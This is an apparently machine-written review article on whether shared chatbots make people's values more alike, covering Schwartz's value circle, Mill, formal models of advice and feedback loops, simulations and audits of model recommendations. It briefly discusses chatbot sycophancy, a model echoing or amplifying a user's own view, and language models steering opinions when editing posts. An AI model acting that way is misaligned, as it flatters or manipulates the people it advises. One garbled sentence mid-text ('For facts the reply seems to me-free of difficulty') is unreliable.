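# Value homogenisation in AI-mediated advice

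## What it would mean for advice to make people's values more alike

Value homogenisation in AI-mediated advice is the possibility that people who ask the same few chatbots for advice end up acting on more similar values than they otherwise would. A chatbot here is a conversational product built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. People ask chatbots about jobs, marriages, money and quarrels. Because hundreds of millions of people share a handful of models, even a small bias in the advice could affect many decisions. Whether it would make the people deciding more alike is a separate and harder question. Researchers have studied it with mathematical models, tests of what chatbots recommend, experiments on volunteers and records of real conversations, and they sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

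### One dilemma, many askers

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) opens with a person who has been offered a better-paid job in another city but whose partner would rather not move. One of the three dilemmas in its experiment came from a real Reddit post about a similar situation. Suppose thousands of people in this position ask the same chatbot what they should weigh.

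A value is a general aim, such as achievement, loyalty or freedom, that a person uses to settle conflicts across many situations. Most of the people asking will hold both of the values at stake, since they want to get on in their work and they care about their partner. They differ in value priority, the weight a person gives one value relative to the others in a particular judgment. As Rahman and colleagues point out, someone who rates every value 5 on a questionnaire and someone who rates every value 3 have the same priorities, so the researchers subtract each person's average rating before comparing people. Measured this way, one value can't rise without others falling.

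A person's broad ranking of values usually changes over years, but the priorities they apply to a particular judgment depend on context, including what they have just read. A conversation could therefore influence a decision even if its effect on the person's priorities is gone a week later. That temporary effect may be enough to change whether someone moves to another city.

A lean is a chatbot's steady tendency to favour some values or verdicts over others when it gives advice. A chatbot can lean without recommending anything. For example, it might list considerations on both sides and leave the choice to the user, but spend four paragraphs out of five on the user's career. One lopsided answer is weak evidence of a lean, since the user may have asked mostly about their career. To count as a lean, the imbalance has to persist across many users and wordings.

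Much of the confusion in this field comes from conflating three possible outcomes. Output uniformity is similarity among the answers chatbots give, to different users or across different models. A common shift occurs when many people's values move in the same direction, which may leave the differences between them intact. Convergence occurs when people's values become less different from one another. In this report, value homogenisation means convergence in the values people act on. Neither output uniformity nor a common shift is enough to establish it.

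Five invented people illustrate how the three differ. Each has the same job offer and an equally reluctant partner. Each gets a score from 0 (only the partner's wishes matter) to 10 (only the career matters). The last column gives the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how far scores spread around their average.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Ema | Average | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
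| Before asking | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Output uniformity only | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Common shift only | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Convergence only | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1.4 |

If only output uniformity occurs, all five people get nearly the same pro-career reply and keep their original priorities. If only a common shift occurs, the replies differ a great deal. The chatbot advises Ana to stay but look for a better post at home, and it advises Ema to move. Each reply favours career slightly more than the asker did, and everyone moves one point towards career. If only convergence occurs, Ana hears mostly about the career, Ema hears mostly about the partner, and Carla hears about both equally. The extremes move inwards and the average stays the same. So a chatbot with no overall lean could still narrow the range of values if it habitually argued against whatever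 view the user brought. The feared case combines all three, with one slanted answer pulling everyone towards the same point.

People's choices can converge even when their values do not. Suppose the salary is so good that anyone with a score of 2 or more accepts. Before the conversation, only Ana would stay. After the common shift, all five leave, although their priorities differ exactly as much as before. A study could therefore correctly report complete convergence or none, depending on whether it counted decisions or measured values.

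Published studies use these terms more loosely. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit, found that all three tended to favour growth over connection, and warned of "value homogenization". They did not test users, so in the terms used here they found output uniformity with a lean towards growth. Rahman and colleagues tested people and found a common shift but no detectable convergence.

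### Values, opinions, facts and style

Talking to a chatbot can change things other than a person's values, and studies of one kind of change are often cited as evidence of another. Carla might come away with a new opinion, such as that couples should never live apart for work, or a new factual belief, such as that higher rent in the other city would cancel out the raise. Or she might write her reply to the employer in a smoother and more generic style. None of these is a change in how much she cares about achievement or about her partner.

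The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), whose scheme most of this research uses, defines values partly by their generality. They apply across actions and situations, while attitudes and norms usually concern specific ones. Values explain attitudes only loosely, because an attitude tends to involve a trade-off among several values.

The literature that Rahman and colleagues review shows how easily changes in values can be confused with other changes. People who wrote with an assistant slanted towards one side of a debate later reported attitudes that leaned the same way. Long dialogues with a language model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Stories written with AI ideas resembled one another more than stories written without them. These findings concern opinions on an issue, beliefs about facts, and creative output, and inferring a change in values from any of them takes a further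 step that can fail. Ben may turn the job down after he learns about the rent, without his priorities changing. Dev's priorities may drift towards achievement while his opinions on every public question stay the same. Style is probably the weakest stand-in for values, since five people can send the same polished refusal for five different reasons.

### The Schwartz circle

Researchers need a way to map people's values before they can say that those values have changed or become more alike. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance, and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. The original theory arranges ten of them on a circle. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue in the same act, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Defying an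 authority, for example, serves self-direction but goes against conformity. People do hold opposed values, but they pursue them through different acts at different times.

The circle has two axes. On one, openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition). On the other, self-enhancement (achievement and power) is opposite self-transcendence, which consists of benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Hedonism sits between openness and self-enhancement. The boundaries between values are drawn for convenience. Schwartz compares the circle to the continuum of colours, and the 2012 paper divides the same circle into nineteen narrower values, splitting self-direction, for instance, into freedom of thought and freedom of action.

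The circle also divides into two halves. Values with a personal focus concern outcomes for oneself, and values with a social focus concern outcomes for other people or established institutions. In the job offer example, achievement and money fall on the personal side, and devotion to a partner falls on the social side. Personal focus also includes curiosity and independence of mind, and social focus includes obedience to rules, so the halves do not correspond to selfishness and kindness.

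Security is hard to classify as personal or social. Schwartz and colleagues put a person's own safety in the personal half and the stability of society in the social half. In his account of the ten values, Schwartz treats security as a boundary value that mainly concerns others. Rahman and colleagues count all of conservation, including personal security, as social. A chatbot that advised Ben to hold on to his safe neighbourhood could therefore score as personal in one study and social in another. When two studies seem to disagree about a lean, the difference may come from how they classify security.

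The 2012 team tested the scheme on 6,059 people in ten countries. Their analyses supported the nineteen distinctions and largely supported the order around the circle, though they used convenience samples and nearly two thirds of the participants were university students. Without using the theory, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, extract 2,288 separate values from Reddit dilemmas, then clustered them step by step and arrived at four groups that line up with Schwartz's four. This gives the scheme some further support, but less than the close match suggests, because they chose the number four themselves and GPT-4o, which also named the clusters, had presumably been trained on a good deal of psychology.

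### Where the advice comes from

A chatbot can have a lean on careers without anyone programming an opinion into it. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. It picks up regularities in how people write, including how they write to someone torn between a job and a partner. Developers then tune the model through supervised fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kind of answer they rated highly more likely. Developers also give the model written rules, either during training or as instructions that it receives before the user's first message. For example, Rahman and colleagues instructed ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in their experiment to act as a thinking partner and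 not to recommend an action or advocate a value. Any of these steps might introduce a lean, and Chen and colleagues name the training text and the human ratings as possible origins.

### The worry

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) set out the case for concern in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, published as an Opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. It reviews other people's studies and contains no new data.

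Sourati and colleagues expect language models to narrow people's language, perspectives and ways of reasoning. They give three reasons. First, a model that learns statistical regularities favours what is frequent in its data and smooths over what is rare. Because the data over-represent English-speaking, wealthy and Western populations, its answers drift towards what is typical of those populations. Second, models spread uniform ideas at scale. Schools, books and search engines also spread uniform ideas, but a reader has to absorb and adapt them, whereas a chatbot supplies the finished reasoning. Third, people take up the models' phrasing and framing and publish what they write, which developers then use to train the next models.

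At least for values, the evidence is weaker than the argument. The cited evidence about AI models comes from a study that ran GPT-3.5 a thousand times on questions from the World Values Survey and a moral questionnaire. The model's answers varied far less than those of people from diverse cultures, and were closer to the answers of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The study measured how uniform the outputs were, and the model is now several generations old. The low variance also isn't very surprising, because a thousand runs of one model seem more like one respondent answering a thousand times than like a thousand respondents.

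For evidence about people, Sourati and colleagues rely on studies of style, opinions and ideas. People who got help from ChatGPT in creative tasks produced more detailed ideas that were also more alike. People who wrote with an assistant built to praise or criticise social media moved towards its stance. This shows that a slanted assistant can move opinions, but the researchers chose the slant, and two assistants with opposite slants could just as well make people's opinions less alike. None of these studies measured anybody's value priorities.

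The paper reports that when people use language models to polish their writing, the text reveals less about their politics, personality, gender and age. It treats this as a loss of diversity, which is true of the writing itself. But a researcher who infers values from what people write could mistake more similar prose for more similar values.

Sourati and colleagues don't claim that more variety is always better. They grant that diversity can make coordination and communication harder, and that a standard language can reduce prejudice against people who speak a dialect. They also say that long-term studies of people who rely on these systems are lacking.

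### When convergence would be a loss

Part of their case for diversity is that groups whose members reason differently outperform groups made up of the most able individuals. This supports varied reasoning when a group shares a problem and some solutions are better than others for everyone. It doesn't apply easily to the job offer, where the right answer may differ for Ana and Ema. An older argument, from the philosopher John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), gives stronger support for diversity of values.

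Mill wanted "different experiments of living" so that people could test the worth of different ways of life in practice. If Ana stays and Ema goes, Ben can look at both of them in ten years and learn something. If everybody goes, nobody finds out what staying would have been like. This argument against convergence holds even when each person's own choice was sensible, because the loss falls on the people who would have learned from watching.

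He also argued that custom may suit customary people in customary circumstances and be wrong for somebody else, much as a man can't get a coat to fit unless a tailor makes it to his measure or he has a warehouseful to choose from. This objection applies to a chatbot only if it fails to fit its advice to the person. A chatbot that asked enough questions could do so, and people with similar lives would then get similar advice for a good reason.

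Mill also thought that judgment, like a muscle, improves only with use, and that someone who does a thing merely because it is the custom makes no choice. This is a serious objection to depending on any adviser. It applies even if the adviser gives each person different, perfectly fitted advice, so it is a separate concern from people becoming alike.

Mill limits his defence of individuality to things that do not primarily concern others. The job offer concerns a partner, and any conflict between personal and social focus involves other people almost by definition. His case for variety is strongest on matters like how to spend one's own evenings and considerably weaker on what one owes a spouse.

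Mill distinguished change from variety. The conformity he feared allowed change, "provided all change together", as when fashions in dress change twice a year but everyone still dresses alike. Chatbots could likewise change a population's values a great deal without making them more varied. Mill's explanations for conformity are also familiar today. He wrote that people "now read the same things", and he blamed education, commerce and better communications. His worry may still be justified, but its age is a reason to ask what chatbots would add to a process he already thought well advanced.

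However, people sometimes come to agree because they have learned something, as Mill himself pointed out in the second chapter of the same book. He wrote that as humanity improves, the number of undisputed doctrines will keep growing, which is healthy when the doctrines are true and dangerous when they are false. He saw a drawback even to agreement on true doctrines, because people understand a truth less vividly once they no longer have to defend it. He wished that teachers would find some substitute for the missing opponent.

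For facts the reply seems to me-free of difficulty.

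## Formal models of how one adviser could narrow a population's values

An adviser that leans the same way with everyone can make people's values more alike, or it can shift those values without narrowing their spread. The simple algebraic model below distinguishes these cases. Its numbers are invented, so it doesn't estimate the effects of real chatbots, but it shows which quantities researchers would need to measure.

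### An illustrative model

Put a person's value priority at x, on the same scale as before, from 0 (partner) to 10 (career). The chatbot has a common lean, c, which is the position it would recommend to a user it knew nothing about. It also follows the user to some degree, s. If s is 0, everybody hears the same advice, and if s is 1, each person hears their own view back. The advice, a, is a blend:

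a = (1 − s)c + sx

The person then moves part of the way from x towards a. That fraction is the uptake, w. Putting the two steps together gives:

new x = (1 − k)x + kc, where k = w(1 − s)

Everyone moves the same fraction, k, of their distance to c, so people far from c move further than people near it. The gap between any two people shrinks to (1 − k) times its original size, and so does the standard deviation.

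Suppose people go three tenths of the way towards what they hear, so w = 0.3. If the chatbot ignores who is asking (s = 0), the SD falls to 70% of its old value. If it mostly follows the user (s = 0.8), k is only 0.06 and the SD falls to 94%. For the five people with the job offer, a lean of c = 8 works out like this:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Ema | Average | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
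| Before asking | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Same advice for all (s = 0) | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Advice follows the user (s = 0.8) | 1.4 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

A chatbot can also overshoot the user's own values. At s = 1.2, it would urge a career-minded user to be even more career-minded, and the SD would grow to 106% of its original value. Sycophancy can therefore weaken convergence or reverse it, depending on its strength.

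These figures describe one conversation. The long-term effect also depends on how far, if at all, people drift back to their old priorities between conversations. If they don't drift back, ten conversations at k = 0.06 leave only 54% of the original SD. If they recover half of the lost ground before each new conversation, the SD just before each one settles at about 94% of the original. If they recover only a tenth, it settles at about 65%.

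The model also unrealistically gives everyone the same uptake. When uptake varies, a single adviser can create differences between people who listen and people who don't. If two people both start at 5, and one moves six tenths of the way to 8 while the other ignores the advice, they end up 1.8 points apart.

### When everyone moves by the same amount

Suppose the chatbot's advice to each user is x + b, where x is the user's position and b is a fixed amount. If each user gives the advice weight w, everyone moves by wb. This common shift leaves the SD unchanged.

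Shifting everyone's priorities by the same amount can change many decisions without narrowing the spread of priorities. Suppose priorities follow a bell curve and the population divides 50-50 over taking a job. A shift of 0.4 standard deviations (SD) moves the split to about 66-34, so roughly 155,000 of every million people facing that choice would decide differently. Convergence on the midpoint, by contrast, could halve the SD and leave the split at 50-50, because nobody crosses from one choice to the other.

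### One adviser or many

People took slanted advice from parents, priests and friends long before chatbots existed. A single system is usually treated differently because the biases of separate advisers partly cancel. Suppose each adviser has an independent bias, typically of 2 points in one direction or the other. The average bias of n advisers then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, to about 1 point for four advisers and 0.2 for a hundred. A population that spreads itself over a hundred advisers is pushed in both directions, so its average hardly moves. If everyone uses the same adviser, the bias stays at 2 points however many people ask.

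This argument applies to the population's average and is much weaker when applied to diversity. If each person moves three tenths of the way towards a friend picked at random from the same population, the SD falls to 76% of its original value, compared with 70% for the single chatbot at s = 0. About four fifths of the narrowing with the chatbot would also occur if people compromised with random friends. So the stronger objection to a shared adviser is that everyone inherits the same bias.

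Using several chatbots would help only if their biases were independent, which seems doubtful. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared models' choices on a task with no correct answer to what people marked while reading, and found that the models resembled one another. If the biases of five chatbots correlate at 0.5, their average bias is typically still 77% as large as a single chatbot's, compared with 45% if the biases were independent. At that correlation, adding more chatbots never reduces it below 71%.

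### Two firms and one ranking

The best-known formal result about shared advisers concerns hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that decisions can get worse when decision-makers who used to judge separately all turn to the same algorithm, a situation known as algorithmic monoculture. This can happen even without a change in conditions that makes everyone fail together, which is the usual worry about monoculture.

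In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. The candidates have a true order of merit, which neither firm can see. A firm can rank them itself, with some error, or use an algorithm's ranking, which has less error but is identical for both firms. The firms pick in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

Their theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on the same list. The firm that picks second would then prefer the first candidate on a new independent ranking to the second candidate on the shared one. Second, a firm that picks second must do better when its rival ranks less accurately, because the rival then leaves better candidates available. When both conditions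 hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever the other does, even though the combined quality of the two hires would be higher if neither firm adopted it.

The proof uses an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own ranking. If that firm went back to its own ranking and the rival then did the same, the rival would leave better candidates for the first firm, and the two firms' total would rise.

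It isn't obvious how serious the loss is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tightly bounded the welfare loss in a hiring market with advice, and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk overall. Lower total welfare is also only one kind of harm. An applicant whom the shared ranking underrates may be rejected by every employer, even if the average hire is fine.

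The theorem doesn't transfer directly to advice about values because it assumes a true ranking and a prize that only one party can take. Ana's decision to stay with her partner doesn't take away anything Ema wanted. But as in the theorem, advice about values can be good for each person who follows it and still worse for all of them together. The most likely harm is that nobody gets to see how the other choice turns out, a loss Mill described.

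### A loop that counts the same evidence twice

So far the adviser's lean has been fixed. But developers train chatbots partly on what users write and prefer, so users also influence the chatbots. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this feedback loop. Lock-in is a state in which one set of beliefs or values is dominant and very hard to dislodge.

The model has one chatbot and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. At every step, each takes a new, noisy measurement. Each keeps a private estimate based only on its own measurements, and an overall estimate that also uses the information it receives. Users report only their overall estimates, and only to the chatbot, which combines them and broadcasts the result. Each user then incorporates the broadcast into their own overall estimate.

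In each exchange, the chatbot gives weight λ1 to the user's belief, and the user gives weight λ2 to the chatbot's belief. Qiu and colleagues interpret λ1 as the strength of the chatbot's training on human preferences. A weight of 1 means taking the other side's stated confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means discounting it tenfold.

The chatbot and its users each treat the other's reports as independent evidence, even though part of each report is their own evidence coming back. Ana tells the chatbot what she thinks. The next broadcast includes her view, she takes it as confirmation, and she reports the same view with more confidence. For each unit of the chatbot's confidence, each of the N − 1 users takes on λ2, and the chatbot then takes on λ1 of what each user reports, so the amount that returns is (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2. If this product is greater than 1, confidence grows exponentially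 while real evidence arrives one measurement at a time. New measurements soon have almost no influence, and the group keeps whatever error it had early on. If the product is less than 1, the repeated evidence fades and new measurements outweigh it.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the overall estimate converges to the truth with probability one at or below the threshold, and with probability zero above it. (The printed theorem uses the symbol for the private estimate, which would converge to the truth in any case, but the proof is about the overall estimate.) They also ran the model 15 times at each of three values of the product. The runs approached the truth at 0.9 and 1.0, though with too much confidence at 1.0, and every run settled on a false value at 1.1.

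### How far the threshold can be trusted

The threshold looks easy to cross. With 100 users, two weights just above 0.1 are enough. By the same arithmetic, 100 million users would need weights of only 0.0001, which would make lock-in almost inevitable for any popular chatbot.

But this depends on the chatbot adding up its users' confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ1 would equal 1/(N − 1) and the number of users would cancel out. Lock-in would then require λ2 above 1, which means users would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Nobody has shown that training on millions of conversations resembles the sum more than the average. Qiu and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, noting that people tend to scale down their trust as a group grows, and that a poll of five million may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends.

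A bigger difficulty in applying this model to values is that it assumes a single true answer. People end up agreeing on both sides of the threshold because they are all measuring the same thing. The threshold separates agreement on the truth from agreement on an error, and doesn't measure diversity. In the job offer example, Ana and Ema would settle on the same priority even on the harmless side, which is the outcome in dispute.

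The basic model also holds trust fixed. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues let trust differ between users and change over time. The result still holds if trust changes slowly enough and the users' combined trust products stay above 1 by some margin. A run of bad advice that made people suddenly wary could violate either condition.

Finally, the users do not know that they are in a loop. Someone who knew that the chatbot had learned from people like her would discount its agreement, and a developer could try to discount text that earlier models had already influenced. Imperfect corrections would be enough if they brought the product below 1. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking, and abilities that models acquire without human data, as forces against lock-in, but leave open how these would interact with the loop.

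### A hundred simulated users

Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation in words to get closer to real opinions. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played both the 100 users and the authority they consulted. The topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. One topic was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not stepping down when ill. In each round, the authority read beliefs from the group and stated one of its own. The users then read a line stating how much they trusted the authority and revised their beliefs. A larger model, GPT-4.1, placed every belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

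On the Ginsburg question, the users started in two camps, with an average opinion near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all were close to 0.9. Opinions on all four topics ended near one extreme or the other, and the pattern held across eight runs.

The instructions probably explain much of this. They required users to state a belief in under ten words, take an unambiguous stance, and not call the issue complex. They required the authority to choose one belief from those already in the group. Under these rules, the authority can remove opinions from circulation but can't add any, and users who may not hedge have few options besides extreme positions. In the published transcripts, the authority sometimes wrote a new sentence anyway. Still, the run seems to show what happens when everyone must take a side and a single authority chooses which one. The separate analysis of real chat logs by Qiu and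 colleagues doesn't depend on these prompts.

### Retraining on what users write

Sourati and colleagues expect the feedback loop through training data to strengthen homogenisation, but two models from 2026 suggest that it may not.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writers who each have a preferred style and feel some pressure to conform to the language model's. If the language model never changes, each writer settles on a blend of the two styles, and the differences between writers shrink as the pressure rises. The algebra closely resembles that of the illustrative model, but a result about style doesn't automatically apply to values.

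In the next step of the analysis, developers retrain the model on what the writers produce. If every writer feels the same pressure, the model's style moves to a weighted average of the writers' preferred styles, and the differences between writers stay as they were with the fixed model. The model's original style no longer affects the final result. Applied to values, this means that a chatbot that began with a lean towards careers would end up with the average priority of the people whose text its developers used. This holds only if developers add nothing of their own, because each new round of human ratings or written rules could put the lean back.

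Distinct styles can survive if each author has a personal model that learns mostly from that author. Thejaswi and colleagues also let authors choose how far to conform. Authors who gain clarity from the standard style may conform more than is good for the group, because they don't consider how their distinctiveness benefits others.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI to a network of people who learn from each other. It starts from the statistician Morris DeGroot's classic model, in which everyone repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of their contacts' beliefs. The AI absorbs a weighted average of everyone's beliefs at some speed and feeds the result back to them. Everyone ends up in complete agreement with the AI, but they would have agreed with each other without it, because averaging in a connected network always leads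 to consensus. The AI only changes where the consensus falls and whose starting beliefs count most.

The closer that consensus is to the average of everyone's initial information, the better the outcome. When retraining is slow, developers can choose training weights that improve on human learning alone across a wide range of networks. When it is too fast, no robust range of such weights exists, because the AI keeps absorbing beliefs it has just shaped. In a version with a majority and a minority who mostly listen to their own side, training that over-represents the majority makes the outcome steadily worse as the two sides separate. Favouring the minority helps at moderate separation but can make the outcome worse when separation is strong.

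Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global system with several local ones that each learn from a restricted group or topic. The local systems improve learning in every case they consider, and replacing them with a global one worsens learning on at least one topic. This result is relevant to the effects of a single adviser, but it again concerns questions with a true answer. For values, the model is mostly useful as a warning that whoever chooses which users' text goes into training also partly decides whose priorities everyone else moves towards.

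### When AI rewrites what people say

A model that always ends in consensus is no use for estimating how much disagreement survives. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which people keep part of their original view. The AI in this model edits the posts people share with each other on a social network, rather than giving advice.

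They first tested whether such editing is neutral. Nine language models from five families drafted or improved posts on 13 contested topics. They were told to preserve the writer's voice and meaning, but they still shifted the views expressed. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism on average. Models from different families had largely similar biases, which is another reason to doubt that several chatbots act as independent advisers.

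In the network model, a person's opinion at each step is partly the one they started with and partly an average of their contacts' opinions as edited by the AI. The weight on the starting opinion is the person's stubbornness. In the simplest version, editing turns an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the AI's neutral point. This is the advice equation from the illustrative model, with m in place of s and ν in place of c.

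The network can amplify the effect of the edits, since people respond to edited posts and the AI then edits their responses. If m = 0.8, one edit moves the average post a fifth of the way to ν. If everyone also has a stubbornness of 0.3 and influence in the network is evenly balanced, the average opinion eventually moves 32% of the way to ν, or 1.6 times the one-off bias. With a stubbornness of 0.1, it moves 64% of the way. Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with editing patterns estimated from their test. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

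The analysis concentrates on the average, but the equation also has implications for diversity. If everybody hears everyone else equally, editing adds the same amount to each person's opinion, so the differences between people are the same as they would be without AI. If the network consists of two communities that never hear each other, editing pulls both towards ν. With m = 0.8 and a stubbornness of 0.3, the gap between their averages falls to 68% of what it would be without AI. The same AI could therefore cause convergence in a divided society but not in a well-mixed one.

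A platform can also change the neutral point for everybody at once. On X, the chatbot Grok adds background to posts through the "Explain this post" feature. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the feature's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion. Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. When they deleted one of the four guidelines in the instructions, which included "challenging mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant.

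The weakest part of this research is its evidence about how people behave, because no participant accepted or rejected an edit, or read an edited post and changed their mind. The amplification follows from the assumed stubbornness, and Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform to measure the effect.

### Neutral and personalised chatbots

In the illustrative model, the chatbot personalises its advice by moving its verdict closer to the user's own. A chatbot can also keep its verdict and tailor the argument to the user, which might increase the weight users give the advice. If s stays at 0 and w rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the SD falls to 50% of its original value instead of 70%. Personalisation could therefore protect or reduce diversity, depending on whether the chatbot adapts its verdict or only its argument.

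Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, ran a simulation that separately varied a chatbot's stance and the information it received about each person. Language models played the members of 50,000 group discussions about 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Over seven rounds, each simulated person exchanged views with another person and, in most conditions, with the chatbot, and remembered the last four exchanges. The researchers told the chatbot to agree, disagree or stay neutral, and gave it the person's latest answer, a profile with details such as religion, or no information about the person.

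The outcome was the difference between a group's final average rating on a five-point scale and the final average from the same discussion without a chatbot. In mixed groups, a chatbot that disagreed with a person made a difference of 0.123 points when it knew nothing about them and 0.211 when it had their profile. A neutral chatbot had the smallest effect, 0.069 points in mixed groups, but its effect was 0.123 in groups of like-minded people. Grisold and Schneider think that discussion moves like-minded groups towards an extreme, and that a neutral chatbot pulls them back to the middle.

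These effects are small, since even 0.211 is about a fifth of one step on the scale. The measure is a distance, so it ignores direction and can't be negative. Random variation between runs will therefore produce some difference even if the chatbot has no effect, so part of the smallest figure may be chance. A difference in averages also can't show whether the members of a group became more alike.

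Even a chatbot made neutral to correct a lean would make like-minded groups more similar to one another if it drew each group towards the middle. Grisold and Schneider suggest that regulators might require an instruction to be neutral as a defence against extremism, but acknowledge that this could also reduce the diversity of views.

### What simulated people cannot show

Only experiments on people can measure how far people follow advice, because in a simulation the researchers supply that themselves. Qiu and colleagues told their simulated users that they had "moderately high trust" in the authority. Grisold and Schneider included no such statement, but the advice in their study was followed by a language model continuing a prompt, and language models have a known tendency to go along with what they read.

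Simulated populations are also a poor instrument for measuring diversity. Grisold and Schneider note that language models flatten the variety within social groups when they imitate them. If the simulated population is too uniform at the start, it can't show how much a chatbot would have narrowed the real one. Mixing several models doesn't solve this. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* states that "A population simulated from several models is not several populations." Across statements, the effects that Grisold and Schneider found with one model correlated with those from another at only 0.3 to 0.4, so which opinions moved depended a good deal on which model simulated the people.

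Stating a view is also different from acting on it. A simulated Ana can report a new priority in a few seconds, but she has no partner to tell or flat to give up, and the researchers decide how long she remembers the conversation. Grisold and Schneider present their findings as seven hypotheses to test on human participants.

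## Audits of what chatbots advise and how far they agree

In an audit, researchers give many language models the same dilemmas, record what they recommend, and work out which values the recommendations favour. They then compare the models with one another and with people. Audits are attempts to measure the common lean, c, which was assumed in the illustrative model's worked examples. Researchers have found a good deal of output uniformity, but it is harder to say how much of it is peculiar to chatbots, because most people would give the same advice on many dilemmas.

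### How an audit works

An auditor who asks chatbots about the job offer first has to decide what counts as an answer. It might be a choice between two options, a choice among four, a judgement about who is at fault, or free text. The auditor also has to connect answers to values, either by labelling the options in advance or by coding the model's explanation afterwards.

Each dilemma in Chen and colleagues' study had two options, which GPT-4o labelled with the values they represented. For instance, one person on r/AskWomenAdvice was deciding whether to move to a city (fulfilment) or stay in a small town (stability). Two researchers checked 800 labels and accepted 92% of them. The models read each dilemma and returned only their choice. Chen and colleagues then calculated how often each value won against each of the others. If growth competes with connection in 200 dilemmas and a model chooses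 growth in 120, growth has a win rate of 60% against connection. A value's overall score is the average of its win rates against the three other values.

Connection had the lowest score in all three models. Growth scored higher than security, but not reliably higher than achievement. Choices also varied with the subject, with all three models choosing security more often and growth less often for posts from r/AskWomenAdvice than for posts from r/CareerAdvice.

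A win rate of 50% isn't necessarily neutral, though, because people tend to ask for advice when something has gone wrong. If most posts about friendship describe friends who behave badly, a sensible adviser would often choose against connection, and so would most readers. Because no people answered these dilemmas, it's hard to tell whether the results reflect a bias in the models or in the posts.

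Limiting the answer to two options also excludes much of what a real chatbot would say, such as suggesting that Ben try the new job for six months. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframing of the problem to the original two options. Models matched people's choices much better when people picked an added option than when they picked an original one, mostly because both often chose the compromise. A forced choice may therefore exaggerate how one-sided the advice is. It may also miss a different kind of uniformity, in which Ana and Ema are both told to compromise.

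### A near-perfect correlation

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared models with people, using 3,000 Reddit posts that asked for advice about work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers divided these twenty actions into five questions with four options each, creating a dataset of 15,000 questions called VALACT-15K. Five models from American companies and five from Chinese companies answered the questions, although Grok-4 answered only a tenth of them. Forty-seven people in the United States also answered about 107 questions each.

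Huang and colleagues calculated the percentage of the time each model chose each of ten values, then correlated the resulting profiles. A correlation of 1 means two profiles rise and fall together exactly, and −1 means they are opposites. Every pair of models scored between 0.99 and 1.00, while pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. They conclude that current training produces a "strikingly homogenized" moral profile whatever country the model comes from.

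The models are more alike than people are, but the gap between 0.99 and the typical human figure exaggerates the difference, partly because the models answered many more questions. Suppose two people have the same preferences, and their true percentages for the ten values vary with an SD of 4 points (an invented figure). With 107 answers each, chance alone would move each percentage by about 3 points, and their measured profiles would correlate at only about 0.66. Two models with identical preferences and 15,000 answers each would correlate above 0.99. People are also less consistent. When the researchers repeated a question with the options in a different order, participants gave the same answer 69% of the time. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a correlation of −0.79, so some of these people did have very different priorities.

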